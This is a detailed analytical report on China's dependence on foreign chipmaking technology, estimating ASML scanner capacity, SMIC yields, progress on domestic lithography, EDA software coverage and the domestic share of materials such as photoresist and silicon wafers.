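The 2024 shipments are only part of the fleet. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese factories had acquired about 343 ASML immersion scanners by early 2026. About 270 were NXT:1980i machines, 28 were the more advanced NXT:2050i and 2100i, and about 45 were NXT:1970i or older models. The estimate is a sum of imports from public data, so it includes machines that are in storage, broken or stripped for parts.

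Scanner counts are easy to get wrong. Tom's Hardware corrected *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) because a mistranslation had turned ASML's planned annual worldwide output into a total for China. Counts also mix up categories of machine. The AI Futures Project writes that China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, which is hard to reconcile with 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone unless the 180 covers only some types of DUV machine.

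The 343 machines also seem to be far more than Chinese factories can fully use. At 1.33 million passes a year each, they could make 457 million. SMIC would need 29 million to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month. CXMT would need 54 million to make the 300,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected it to reach, if each DRAM wafer takes 15 immersion passes. The remaining 374 million would be enough for about 3.1 million wafers of older chips a month, at ten passes each. That is almost twice the world's DRAM wafer output, based on the same SemiAnalysis report. Many of the machines must therefore be idle, stored for later or running slowly, and 1.33 million may be too high an average for China.

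### Why SMIC makes fewer wafers than its scanners allow

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these forecasts conservative, and the figures exclude the factories that Huawei is building for itself. A capacity of 60,000 a month is 720,000 wafers a year, about a quarter of what the 90 scanners could print in the central case if used for nothing else.

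Fedasiuk and Torres calculated how much lithography China has bought, while SemiAnalysis estimated how many wafers complete production lines can start. A line also needs clean rooms, experienced engineers, and etching, deposition and measurement machines, which American rules restrict for advanced factories. Most of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from limits on these other needs and from scanners that print memory or mature chips.

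A ban on new scanners would therefore take a long time to limit SMIC. Even its planned 80,000 wafers a month would need only 29 scanners in the central case and 72 in the pessimistic one. China could expand 7 nm production by moving scanners from mature lines to advanced ones, a possibility the AI Futures Project overlooks when it argues that, without capable domestic scanners, China can expand this production only through imports that the Dutch government controls. But mature factories would lose output, and the machines would need to be reinstalled and recalibrated, which ASML might refuse to do.

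### From wafers to working dies

Scanner capacity has to be multiplied by yield, because only working dies are useful for AI. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 0.14 defects per square centimetre for SMIC's 7 nm process, about double TSMC's. By a simple yield formula, 57% of 400 mm² Ascend 950 dies would work at SMIC's defect density, compared with 76% at TSMC's. SMIC would get about 82 working dies from each wafer.

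Making the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI forecasts for 2026 would take about 3 million dies, or 37,000 wafers at that yield, which is 5% of SMIC's forecast capacity for the year. Even if only 20% of the dies worked, Huawei would need 15% of the capacity. Wafer output is therefore unlikely to limit Ascend production in 2026 unless SMIC gives most of its capacity to other products, which it may well do. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gives Ascend dies a fairly small share because small phone processors are better business when yields are poor. That would explain why Liang and Li see a shortage of 7 nm capacity.

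SemiAnalysis reports that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, but that figure is too high. A wafer holds only about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers would hold 1.6 million even if every die worked. At a defect density of 0.14, they would give about 630,000 working dies a month, or 7.6 million a year, so "millions" is right for a year's production.

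The capacity figure also combines processes that suit different products. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3, which SMIC uses for the Kirin 9030, will not work for data-centre chips because its yields on large dies will be too low. If SMIC converts lines from N+2 to N+3, the "7 nm and below" figure stays the same, but SMIC could make fewer Ascend dies.

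### Four stages for a domestic scanner

Reports about Chinese scanners often use the word "production" loosely. A company can produce scanners that no factory uses to make chips, so it helps to separate four stages by the evidence that would prove each one.

| Stage | Evidence that would prove it | Chinese immersion scanners | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Printed patterns that outsiders have measured | Reported since 2023, no public measurements | Makes light but no chips |
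| Trial | A chipmaker runs test wafers on the machine | SMIC and Huawei, according to press reports | No evidence |
| Production | Chips on sale with layers that the machine printed | No evidence | No evidence |
| Volume | Repeat orders and dozens of machines in daily use | 5 or 12 machines planned for 2026 | No evidence |

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the oldest Chinese scanner company, shows how wide the gap between stages can be. It was founded with state backing in 2002 and launched a dry DUV scanner for 90 nm chips in 2011, which never sold steadily. In December 2023, social media posts indicated that its immersion scanner for 28 nm chips, the SSA800, was ready. The posts then disappeared, according to TechInsights' *SMEE's 193nm Immersion Tool*. As of July 2026, SMEE's website did not list the machine in its product overview, as Raaijmakers noted.

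SMEE has done much better with simpler machines. Raaijmakers' industry sources rate its i-line steppers, which packaging firms and makers of mature chips use, at least as highly as the market leader's. The stepper business, now a separate company called AMIES, says it has 500 machines installed. Because SMEE's success varies so much by machine, claims that do not name one are hard to interpret. City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026) reports that SMEE staff said at the trade show in March that the company's in-house lithography systems had entered mass production with double-digit sales growth. That could be true of steppers alone, so it is not evidence of progress on immersion scanners.

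The strongest evidence for a trial involves an immersion scanner made by Yuliangsheng, a company spun out of the toolmaker SiCarrier. SMIC has been testing the scanner since September 2025, and Huawei is testing it on its own lines. SMIC is combining the machine, which is designed for 28 nm chips, with multi-patterning to reach 7 nm. But TNW reports that SMIC and other factories still use ASML's machines for production.

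Reports disagree about how many machines China will build. A Reuters article that The Straits Times carried in 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, reported that the manufacturer was Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that the plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The Financial Times later reported that Yuliangsheng expected to make 12 in 2026. The two companies share an address in Shanghai, so adding their 2026 figures together could count some machines twice. Delays at Chinese suppliers had held back output by July, according to Slashdot's summary of a Tom's Hardware report. By comparison, ASML makes about 130 immersion scanners a year.

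Buyers' reluctance has also been a problem. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that academics, not industrial engineers, had checked the domestic scanners, and that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine". The trials at SMIC are therefore progress, because toolmakers need such trials to improve their scanners.

### The missing number is speed

Raaijmakers notes that Chinese sources report line widths and overlay but apparently never throughput. A scanner needs to expose around 100 wafers an hour to be commercially viable, and ASML's best immersion machines expose well over 300. Raaijmakers guesses that a Chinese machine would expose only a handful an hour, and thinks the five machines are probably working prototypes. JP Morgan Chase analysts similarly told clients in July 2026 that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability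 over thousands of wafers.

Suppose China has 25 domestic scanners by the end of 2027, each running half the time. At 100 wafers an hour, they could make 11 million passes a year, enough for about 23,000 7 nm-class wafers a month if their overlay were good enough. That is more than a quarter of SMIC's forecast capacity for 2027. At ten wafers an hour, they could support only 2,300 wafers a month. Until someone publishes the scanners' speed, the number built is weak evidence of how many chips they could make.

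### The EUV prototype

China's EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built an EUV prototype that was still years from production. It reportedly contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines or bought second-hand, and about 100 recent graduates are reverse-engineering components. The AI Futures Project compares it to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. ASML's customers began commercial production with EUV in 2019, so a working demonstration can come more than a decade before a machine is ready for production.

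In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a separate EUV light source, which it said had 90% domestic components and would reach the market in three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. ASML's sources produced about 250 W when chipmakers started using EUV in production. Less light means longer exposures, so a 15 W source would make the scanner very slow even if every other part worked perfectly. As with the equipment percentages, the 90% could count parts or their value, and it matters which parts make up the other 10%.

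*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes two Korean professors on why companies announce such prototypes. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-funded projects need results to show. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought the announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He added that the Korean firm Esol could also truthfully say it had built an EUV source and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial chipmaking. Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged in October that China still relies on DUV (ChinaTechNews, *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware*, 2026).

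### Dating the next stage

The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history as a base rate to estimate when Chinese scanners will be ready. One method matches a Chinese machine to an ASML machine and adds the time ASML took to advance from there. It treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's technology in 2007. ASML shipped a scanner capable of 7 nm eight years later, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years after that, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China. A second method counts from the start of each industry's DUV development and gives 2032 to 2038. For EUV, the two methods together give 2037 to 2044.

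The first method's forecast depends heavily on the starting year. UBS, cited by TNW, put Chinese lithography in 2026 at roughly ASML's level in 2004, which would move the range to 2037–2040. Tom's Hardware's comparison with a 2008 machine would give 2032–2035. One expert judgement about a machine that outsiders have not tested can therefore change the forecast by five years.

The base rate may also be too slow. ASML did not build a 7 nm scanner until its customers wanted one, while China already has buyers, published patents and hundreds of ASML machines to take apart. The AI Futures Project lists these advantages along with hacking, hiring ASML's staff and using AI for design and simulation. But China's suppliers of lenses and light sources have far less experience than ASML's had. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully domestic DUV scanners by 2030. Both forecasts could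 be right, because the AI Futures Project's mid-2030s forecast is for large-scale commercial use at 7 nm, not for the existence of a machine. Some factories will probably use domestic scanners in production for less demanding layers before either date.

### How long can the imported scanners last?

If Chinese scanners are years away from large-scale production, China's independence in the meantime depends on whether it can maintain ASML's machines. According to Huxiu, the MATCH Act defines servicing broadly enough to include remote support, spare parts, calibration, software updates, training and help adjusting the process, as well as visits by engineers. As of late November 2026, Congress was considering attaching the bill to its annual defence legislation, with votes likely around mid-December, and the Dutch government was trying to stop it.

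Huxiu reports that Chinese factories can handle some routine maintenance but rely heavily on ASML to calibrate core modules, diagnose complicated faults, and repair or replace parts. Light sources, lenses and the stages that move the wafer all eventually need parts or adjustment. Without ASML's help, the first effect would probably be worse alignment between chip layers (overlay) and more stoppages rather than a sudden halt. Factories making 7 nm-class chips would suffer first because multi-patterning tolerates less error. The same scanner could still print 28 nm chips.

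Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argues that other technicians would soon take over the repairs and that China would then have its own repair industry permanently. ASML has a financial reason to say so. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Fedasiuk and Torres, who want a servicing ban, have the opposite interest. Neither side has published data on how quickly an unserviced scanner deteriorates.

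China's large fleet gives it some protection, because technicians can take parts from one machine to repair another. If a third of the working scanners failed for good each year, 59 of the 298 newer machines would still work after four years and 26 after six. Even 26 would be enough for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in the central case, but SMIC could use all of them only if memory makers and mature factories gave theirs up. If SMIC had only 60 machines, it would fall below the 22 it needs in about two and a half years. The one-third failure rate is a guess, and halving it would more than double these times.

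### What to measure

The most useful single figure would be the share of a country's critical exposures made on domestically built scanners. Critical exposures are the passes that print the layers with the tightest patterns. A simple count of scanners overstates independence. Suppose a factory has 20 ASML scanners that each make 1.33 million passes a year and five Chinese scanners that each make 200,000. The Chinese scanners are 20% of the machines but make only 3.6% of the passes. If the factory uses them only for coarse layers, they make none of the critical exposures.

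| Measure | How to calculate it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Share of critical exposures | Passes on domestic scanners ÷ all passes, critical layers only | Almost nothing |
| Overlay | Misalignment between layers, including layers printed on different machines | Makers' claims |
| Throughput | Good wafers exposed per hour on a real layer | Nothing for Chinese scanners |
| Uptime | Hours available for production ÷ all hours, over at least six months | Nothing |
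| Origin of lens and light source | Maker of each, and whether it can supply more | Press reports and company investments |
| Life without service | Months until overlay or uptime falls below what the process needs | Opinions only |

Overlay and throughput figures have to come from the same machine doing the same work. An immersion scanner can have excellent overlay at ten wafers an hour and poor overlay at 100, because faster movement disturbs both the water and the wafer's position.

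Whether an exposure counts as domestic depends on where the scanner's parts come from. Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly uses second-hand Zeiss lenses, so China's share would be zero if the count also required a domestic lens. The main suppliers of DUV light sources are Gigaphoton of Japan and Cymer, an American company that ASML owns. Beijing RSLaser has supplied sources for SMEE's older machines and is reportedly developing one for a 28 nm scanner. The lens maker to watch is Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, in which a Huawei-backed fund bought a 37% stake for about $15 million in 2023. Delivery of its lenses to a scanner maker would be better evidence of independence than another prototype announcement.

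SMIC has most of the other figures and no reason to publish them, but outsiders could still narrow the range of estimates. Repeat orders in procurement tenders would show that a factory wanted more of a machine after trying it. ASML could report its service revenue from China separately from its sales of new machines there. If Dutch or American rules stop ASML from servicing some factories but not others, analysts could compare the output of the two groups over the following year. That would be the first real evidence of how long the scanners keep working without ASML's servicing.

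## How can dependence on foreign chip-design software be measured?

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to create the patterns that scanners print on chips. Dependence on foreign EDA is harder to measure than dependence on foreign scanners, because people can copy software and it often keeps running after the seller stops supplying it. Analysts use three measures: domestic companies' share of EDA revenue, the share of design steps that domestic tools cover, and the most advanced node at which engineers have finished a chip with domestic tools alone. China's revenue share is low and its coverage of design steps looks high, but nobody has published enough to establish the third measure.

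### The steps of a design

The logic die of an AI accelerator is a digital circuit. Chip-design software turns the designers' text description of the circuit into a layout in roughly the following steps.

| Step | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs the description to check that the circuit behaves as intended |
| Logic synthesis | Translates the description into logic gates, chosen from a library of ready-made cells |
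| Placement and routing | Positions the cells and draws the wires between them |
| Extraction and timing | Calculates the resistance and capacitance of the wires, then checks that signals arrive on time |
| Power integrity | Checks that every part of the chip gets a steady enough voltage |
| Physical verification | Checks the layout against the factory's rules and against the original circuit |

Engineers call the last three steps sign-off, because the layout goes to the factory only after passing them.

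The factory's process design kit (PDK) ties all this to one node. It contains electrical models of the transistors, the properties of the wires, and thousands of layout rules, such as the minimum distance between two wires. The cell library usually comes with it. A kit for SMIC's N+2 process does not work for N+3, and a kit written for one vendor's tools must be rewritten and tested before it works with a rival's.

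Each step needs the previous step's output, so one missing tool can stop the whole design. Engineers can't produce a layout without a routing tool, however good their simulator is. They could skip physical verification, but a foundry would probably reject the layout, because one undetected short circuit can ruin a set of masks that cost millions of dollars.

For the same reason, market concentration understates how much power a single vendor has. Akimitsu's HHI of 2,030 for design software is calculated as if the vendors were substitutes. The three leaders, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, all sell complete flows, but each is strongest at different steps, according to 吴 and 胡 (2025), in *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*, a report for the broker China Galaxy Securities. Siemens specialises in physical verification, so it could delay many Chinese designs even though it has only a sixth of the market.

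### How much of the flow is Chinese?

Empyrean (华大九天), China's largest chip-design software company, says in its 2025 annual report that it covers 80% of the main digital design tools (华大九天, 2026). It launched four of those tools in 2025, for simulation, timing, power integrity and physical verification, so customers have had little time to test them.

吴 and 胡 report that the Chinese industry as a whole has 100% coverage for custom circuits such as memory and analog chips, 80% for digital design, 70% for manufacturing software and 60% for packaging. They took the table from an article co-written by Liu Weiping, Empyrean's chairman, so it is not an independent check. Oddly, the whole industry covers no more of the digital flow than Empyrean does alone. Either the other suppliers mostly duplicate its products or the two counts use different lists.

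The gaps in Empyrean's coverage matter more than the 80% figure. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the company's latest deals target gaps in verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation, which are central to designing an accelerator. Empyrean plans to pay about 219 million yuan ($32.9 million) for a controlling stake in Easy-Logic, a logic-optimisation specialist (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps*). It has also bought about 7.78% of S2C, which makes hardware for testing a design before the chip exists, according to TrendForce. These deals are better evidence of the gaps than the coverage percentage, since a company has little reason to buy what it already does well.

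Coverage figures also don't show which process nodes the tools support. Foundries have certified Empyrean's circuit simulator for 8, 5 and 4 nm processes, its transistor-level power tool for 14 nm, and its physical verification tool for 28 nm. A designer who used only certified Empyrean tools could therefore go no further than 28 nm, the limit of the verification tool. No Chinese foundry sells a 4 nm process, so a foreign foundry must have issued the 4 nm certificate, which does not prove that the simulator works with SMIC's process design kit (PDK). However, tools can be in use at a node before they are certified for it, and 吴 and 胡 put Chinese digital tools at 14 nm overall and 7 nm for some. Empyrean's PDKs cover more than 70% of Chinese foundries' process nodes, but the remaining nodes could include the ones that matter for AI.

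The best evidence for a complete domestic flow is TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026), which reports that Huawei linked several Chinese developers' tools into a working chain and tested it on an actual chip project. He Qing, chairman of Phlexing, one of the developers, whose software handles extraction and power integrity, called the project the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain. If he is right, the Kirin 9030, which went on sale a year earlier, was not designed with such a chain. The announcement did not include the chip's process node or a full list of the tools, so the chip could be a 7 nm accelerator or a 28 nm controller.

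Linking the tools is an achievement because the industry is fragmented. China has more than 100 EDA companies, but fewer than ten have revenue above 100 million yuan, and their tools use different data formats. 吴 and 胡 name Primarius, Semitronix, X-Epic and UniVista among the stronger ones, though their strengths are mostly in particular steps. Synopsys, by comparison, has more than 500 tools.

The list of necessary tools also changes. Liu told 杨 (2026), in *华大九天董事长刘伟平：后摩尔时代工具革命 EDA开辟芯片设计新路径*, that LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking logic circuits in layers, needs a new tool chain. A stacked chip such as the Kirin 9050 Pro, whose two dies reportedly use different SMIC processes, requires software that can work with two PDKs at once. Coverage that is 80% for flat chips could therefore be much lower for stacked ones. Chinese vendors have backed Huawei's plan, but analysts in *Can Huawei’s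 breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) caution that breaking American dominance will be hard.

A complete set of domestic design tools may still produce a worse chip. Suppose weaker placement software makes a 400 mm² die 10% larger. At the 0.14 defects per square centimetre estimated for SMIC, the yield falls from 57% to 54%. Fewer dies also fit on each wafer, so the factory gets about 70 working dies per wafer instead of 82, a 15% loss of output. Measuring only coverage and the node would miss this loss.

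### What revenue share leaves out

吴 and 胡 put Synopsys at 32% of China's EDA market in 2024, Cadence at 29.1%, Siemens at 16.6% and Empyrean at 5.9%. The three leaders' combined share is 82.5% if Synopsys's includes the simulation company Ansys, which it has since bought. All three are also far larger than Empyrean. Synopsys had revenue of $7.05 billion in its 2025 financial year, 38 times Empyrean's 1.325 billion yuan ($184 million), and spent about $2.5 billion of it on research and development. SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.5 Billion in Revenue* (2026) reports the industry's worldwide revenue for the last quarter of 2025, and Empyrean's sales were about 1.3% of that total.

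Even Empyrean's 5.9% share is uncertain. Its 2024 revenue was 1.22 billion yuan, which implies a market of 20.7 billion yuan at that share. But the Galaxy report's own figure for the 2024 market is 15.3 billion yuan, which would give Empyrean 8%. Part of Empyrean's revenue is also unrelated to AI chips, since it sells design software to more than 90% of China's display-panel makers.

The bigger problem is that revenue excludes unlicensed copies of foreign tools, which some Chinese designers use. *内生外延双轮驱动，EDA 龙头全流程覆盖将近* (2025), a note from the broker Zheshang Securities, forecasts that the market will grow from 14 billion yuan in 2024 to 35.4 billion in 2027, partly because China is shifting to paid licences. Suppose designers pay for 100 yuan of software, 6 of it Empyrean's, and use another 25 yuan's worth of foreign tools without paying. If they start paying for those copies, Empyrean's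 share falls from 6% to 4.8%, although nobody has changed tools.

Old licences can make the revenue share understate dependence. Vendors usually rent EDA software for a few years at a time, and some older licences never expire. If foreign companies stopped selling to China, their share of new revenue would soon fall to almost nothing, while most engineers would still be using their software. Legal bans are also an imperfect guide to use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Cadence pleaded guilty to selling EDA tools between 2015 and 2021 to a Chinese military university that Washington had put on its trade blacklist in 2015.

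In-house tools do not appear in revenue figures, and Huawei probably has the most important ones in China. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) says that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit, likely has full access to the source code of a major vendor's tools. It does not name the vendor, and this is a single, tentative claim. If it is true, Huawei can repair the foreign software and adapt it to SMIC's new processes without the vendor's help. The tools would be foreign, but Huawei could keep using them after a cut-off, and neither the domestic nor the foreign share of revenue would include them.

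A company can also earn revenue by selling software it already used in-house, which adds no new capability. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with ties to Huawei, drew attention in October 2025 with design software, but it was for circuit boards and filled no important gap. SiCarrier later added a more advanced tool for making finished chips easier to test, which industry observers attribute to Huawei's HiSilicon. Each sale of that tool will raise China's domestic share, even though Huawei already had the technology.

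### The cut-off of 2025

In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell certain design software to China. The department withdrew the requirement on July 2, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. By 吴 and 胡's dates, the restriction lasted about five weeks.

The letters mainly stopped new sales. Some support apparently stopped too, because Siemens later announced that it had resumed full software and technical services. Software already installed generally kept working until its licence expired. The letters changed little for Huawei, which had lost its access in 2019. Separate American controls on tools for the most advanced chips stayed in force after July.

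A five-week cut tests very little. If licences last three years and expire evenly over time, only about 3% of them expire in five weeks, compared with a third in a year. The difference is larger for a designer who needs every step in the table above. If each of the six steps has its own separately dated licence, the chance that at least one expires is 18% over five weeks and 91% over a year. Real companies often buy tools in bundles that expire together, which lowers these chances, but the odds are still much higher over a year than over five weeks.

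Empyrean's sales do not show a rush to domestic tools. Its revenue grew by about 13% in the first half of 2025, 1% in the third quarter and 9% in the fourth, compared with the same periods of 2024. Cadence reported that its core EDA business grew by 13% worldwide that year. Empyrean's slow growth after the restriction does not prove that its tools were inadequate, because designing an advanced chip takes a year or more and engineers avoid changing software in the middle of a project. Buyers may also have expected Washington to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions, as it did.

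Five weeks was also too short to show what happens when a factory changes its process. An old tool keeps working with an old PDK, but a new node can introduce types of layout rules that the tool wasn't built to check. Without updates, designers could be stuck on N+2 while SMIC moved to N+3.

Huawei's experience since 2019 is a much better test, because it covers several generations of chips and two new SMIC processes. Huawei has kept designing chips throughout, which is strong evidence that a cut-off does not stop a rich company with thousands of engineers, but weak evidence about how a start-up that rents all its tools would fare. A useful national figure would therefore separate companies that have already lost access from those that still depend on annual renewals.

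### One cell library in the Kirin 9030

A finished chip can provide hints about the software used to design it. Ahmad and Wagner found only one standard-cell library in the Kirin 9030, with two fins per transistor. TSMC's N6 process also has a faster library with three. The extra fin carries more current but takes up more space, so designers mostly reserve the faster cells for the paths that limit the chip's speed. Ahmad and Wagner link the lack of these cells partly to China's more limited design software.

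The findings are more credible because the samples came from all three types of processor core, including the fastest, where a designer would be most likely to use fast cells. Mixing cells of two heights also makes placement harder, so weak placement software is a plausible reason to avoid it.

But the published images show only one narrow slice of each core. If fast cells filled 20% of every core and each slice were an independent sample, three slices would miss them 51% of the time. The TSMC comparison has the same weakness. Ahmad and Wagner also measured only compact cells in the N6 chip, a budget processor for which MediaTek had chosen those cells to keep the die small and cheap. Someone who saw only that chip could have concluded that TSMC offered a single library.

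Huawei also had reasons to avoid fast cells, which take up more area and use more power. Extra area is expensive when yields are poor, and the chip's fastest core already draws 4.5 watts. SMIC may not have developed a second library, since each takes months to design and test and N+3 has few customers. The factory supplies the library, so its absence is more direct evidence about SMIC than about placement software.

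The single library is therefore weak evidence of dependence on foreign EDA. A laboratory could test whether Chinese software is the reason for it by opening a chip designed with Western tools and made on the same SMIC process. If that chip also contained only one library, Chinese software would probably not be the reason.

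## How can dependence on foreign materials and machine parts be measured?

Design software can keep running after the seller stops supplying it, but a chip factory uses up materials and wears out machine parts. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites OECD figures showing that some chips require more than a thousand process steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A country that made 99% of those 500 chemicals would still lack five, and a shortage of any one could stop production.

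Liao, in *Inside China's Semiconductor Materials Catch-Up*, puts the mainland Chinese market for chipmaking materials at about $20.5 billion in 2024, less than half of what factories there spent on equipment. The table gives Chinese suppliers' reported share of the main inputs. The figures for gases, slurries and pads come from Chinese materials companies, which have a commercial interest in reporting high shares.

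| Input | What it does | Reported Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mm silicon wafers | The disc that the factory builds chips on | 45–50% |
| Photoresist for chips | Records the pattern from the scanner | about 8% |
| Special gases | Etch, deposit and clean | over 40% |
| Polishing slurries | Flatten the wafer between layers | 30% or more |
| Polishing pads | Press the slurry against the wafer | about 41% |
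| Masks | Carry the pattern that the scanner prints | no reliable figure |
| Packaging films and underfill | Insulate the package's wiring and fill the gap under the die | no reliable figure |

People keep citing old figures for years. Some lists still put Chinese companies' share of China's polishing pad market below 10%, although Dinglong alone had 38.5% in 2025.

### Photoresist by type

Each kind of photoresist responds to one wavelength of light and is usually named after the light source. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines but need more difficult chemistry.

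| Type | Wavelength | Share of Chinese spending, 2024 | Chinese suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 436 and 365 nm | about 16% | over 20% |
| KrF | 248 nm | 37.5% | under 1% or under 5%, depending on the source |
| ArF, including immersion | 193 nm | about 46% | under 1% |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | close to zero | still in development |

The spending figures come from 观研报告网's *中国光刻胶行业发展深度分析与投资前景研究报告（2026-2033年）* (2026), a report by a Chinese market research firm that took them from a resist maker. It puts Chinese firms' share at about 25% for all photoresist in 2024, but only 8% for chip photoresist. The 25% includes resists for circuit boards and display panels, which are much easier to make.

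The 8% is itself an average of very different rates. TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026) reports over 20% for the older types and under 1% for both KrF and ArF. At 20% and 1%, the average would be

0.16 × 20 + 0.84 × 1 = 4%

An earlier article, TrendForce's *China's Photoresist* (2024), gave an upper limit of 5% for KrF, which raises the average to about 5.5%. To reach 8%, Chinese firms would then have to supply about 35% of the older types. Either average is a bad guide to AI chips, because a forecaster who applied 8% to a 7 nm line would overstate the domestic supply of its most important resist at least eightfold. The ArF figure also combines dry resist with the immersion resist that SMIC needs for its finest layers, so the domestic share of immersion resist may be even lower.

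Only three Japanese companies mass-produce EUV resist, but the EUV gap matters less for now because Chinese factories have no EUV scanners to use the resist with.

Some published shares use different denominators without explanation. TrendForce reports that the Chinese company Red Avenue has over 40% of the domestic KrF resist market, but also that China's share of KrF is below 1%. Red Avenue's sales of all semiconductor materials in 2024 were about 303 million yuan, only 14% of the 2.1 billion yuan that Chinese factories spent on KrF resist. The 40% is therefore probably its share of sales by Chinese firms. The 1% also looks too low, because Hengkun, a smaller maker, sold 13.5 million yuan of KrF resist that year, according to TrendForce, which alone is 0.6% of the market. The true share is probably a few percent.

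China aims to make 40% of its photoresist by 2026, up from about 10% in 2024, TrendForce reports. If the goal refers to chip resist, Chinese firms cannot reach it with the older types alone. Supplying all of the g-line and i-line resist would bring their overall share to only 16%, so they would also need about 29% of the KrF and ArF market.

### 300 mm wafers

China is much stronger in wafers. Chinese firms' share of world wafer capacity rose from 3% in 2020 to 28% in 2025, according to *China's Underestimated Semiconductor Silicon Wafer Industry* (2026) by Silverado, a Washington think tank. The report also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that production in China would meet 45% of the country's demand for 300 mm wafers in 2025, up from 25% in 2022. Bernstein's estimate for 2025 is about 50%, according to KrASIA's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026*.

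These shares appear to be based on the number of wafers, and Chinese wafers are cheap. One company operating in China said they sell for half to two-thirds of the usual global price. If Chinese makers supply 45% of the wafers at those prices, they receive only 29–35% of the spending. Customs data also suggest that Chinese wafers are cheaper. In the first four months of 2026, China exported almost 1,000 tonnes of silicon wafers and imported 839 tonnes, yet it paid more for its imports than it earned from its exports.

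The imported wafers probably include those that matter most for AI. KrASIA reports that some advanced chipmaking would still need foreign wafers. Advanced lines use too few wafers to affect the national rate much. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, which is 5% of the planned capacity of one Chinese supplier, Eswin. China could therefore meet its 70% target even if SMIC bought every wafer for those lines abroad. A more useful measure would be the domestic share of wafers used on 7 nm-class lines alone, but nobody has published it.

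### From a sample to volume use

A supplier can have a product for years before a factory trusts it. Advanced factories limit metal contamination to parts per billion or less, because a few stray atoms can ruin a transistor. Liao writes that factories also check for particles, storage stability and consistency between batches. A resist also has to suit the factory's scanners, masks, anti-reflective coatings, developer and etching recipes, so changing it may mean readjusting the other steps.

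Factories take around two to three years to approve a photoresist, and they have good reason to be careful. If 2% of a supplier's batches are bad and a wafer has 12 critical layers, each printed with resist from a different batch, the chance that at least one bad batch touches the wafer is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%.

Analysts can record progress in three stages.

| Stage | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
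| Sample | A factory is testing small amounts | Hengkun's ArF immersion resist |
| Qualified | A factory has approved the product for a named layer and process | Dinglong's immersion ArF resist, which passed a customer's validation before two chipmakers ordered its resists in 2024 |
| Volume use | Repeat deliveries that cover a known share of the factory's needs | Eswin's wafers, with SMIC and CXMT among its major customers |

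Public announcements rarely specify which chip layers a resist is used for, so even Dinglong's place in the table is partly a guess. Its resist may print only the less demanding immersion layers.

The record should count how many lithography steps domestic resists cover, rather than how many domestic products exist. Suppose a process has 80 lithography steps, and domestic resists are in volume use for 20 of them, qualified for another 20 and at the sample stage for 25, while the last 15 have no domestic product. Suppliers could truthfully claim products for 81% of the steps, but the factory has approved domestic resist for only 50% and regularly uses it for 25%. It could not finish a wafer without imports, because each wafer needs all 80 steps.

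A plant's capacity does not show how much of its material chipmakers use. Red Avenue's Shanghai plant can make 1,000 tonnes of chip photoresist a year, but it made 3 tonnes in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 141 in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the plant is still idle, in large part because qualification takes a long time. The same caution applies to the 300-tonne line for KrF and ArF resist that Dinglong opened in March 2026. Xuzhou B&C, a resist maker with investment from Huawei, says leading foundries have verified its KrF and ArF products, but it aims to mass-produce several of the core materials only within five years.

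### Ingredients of the ingredients

Photoresist contains a resin, solvents, and a compound that releases acid when light hits it. In the localization rates above, a resist counts as Chinese even if its resin is Japanese.

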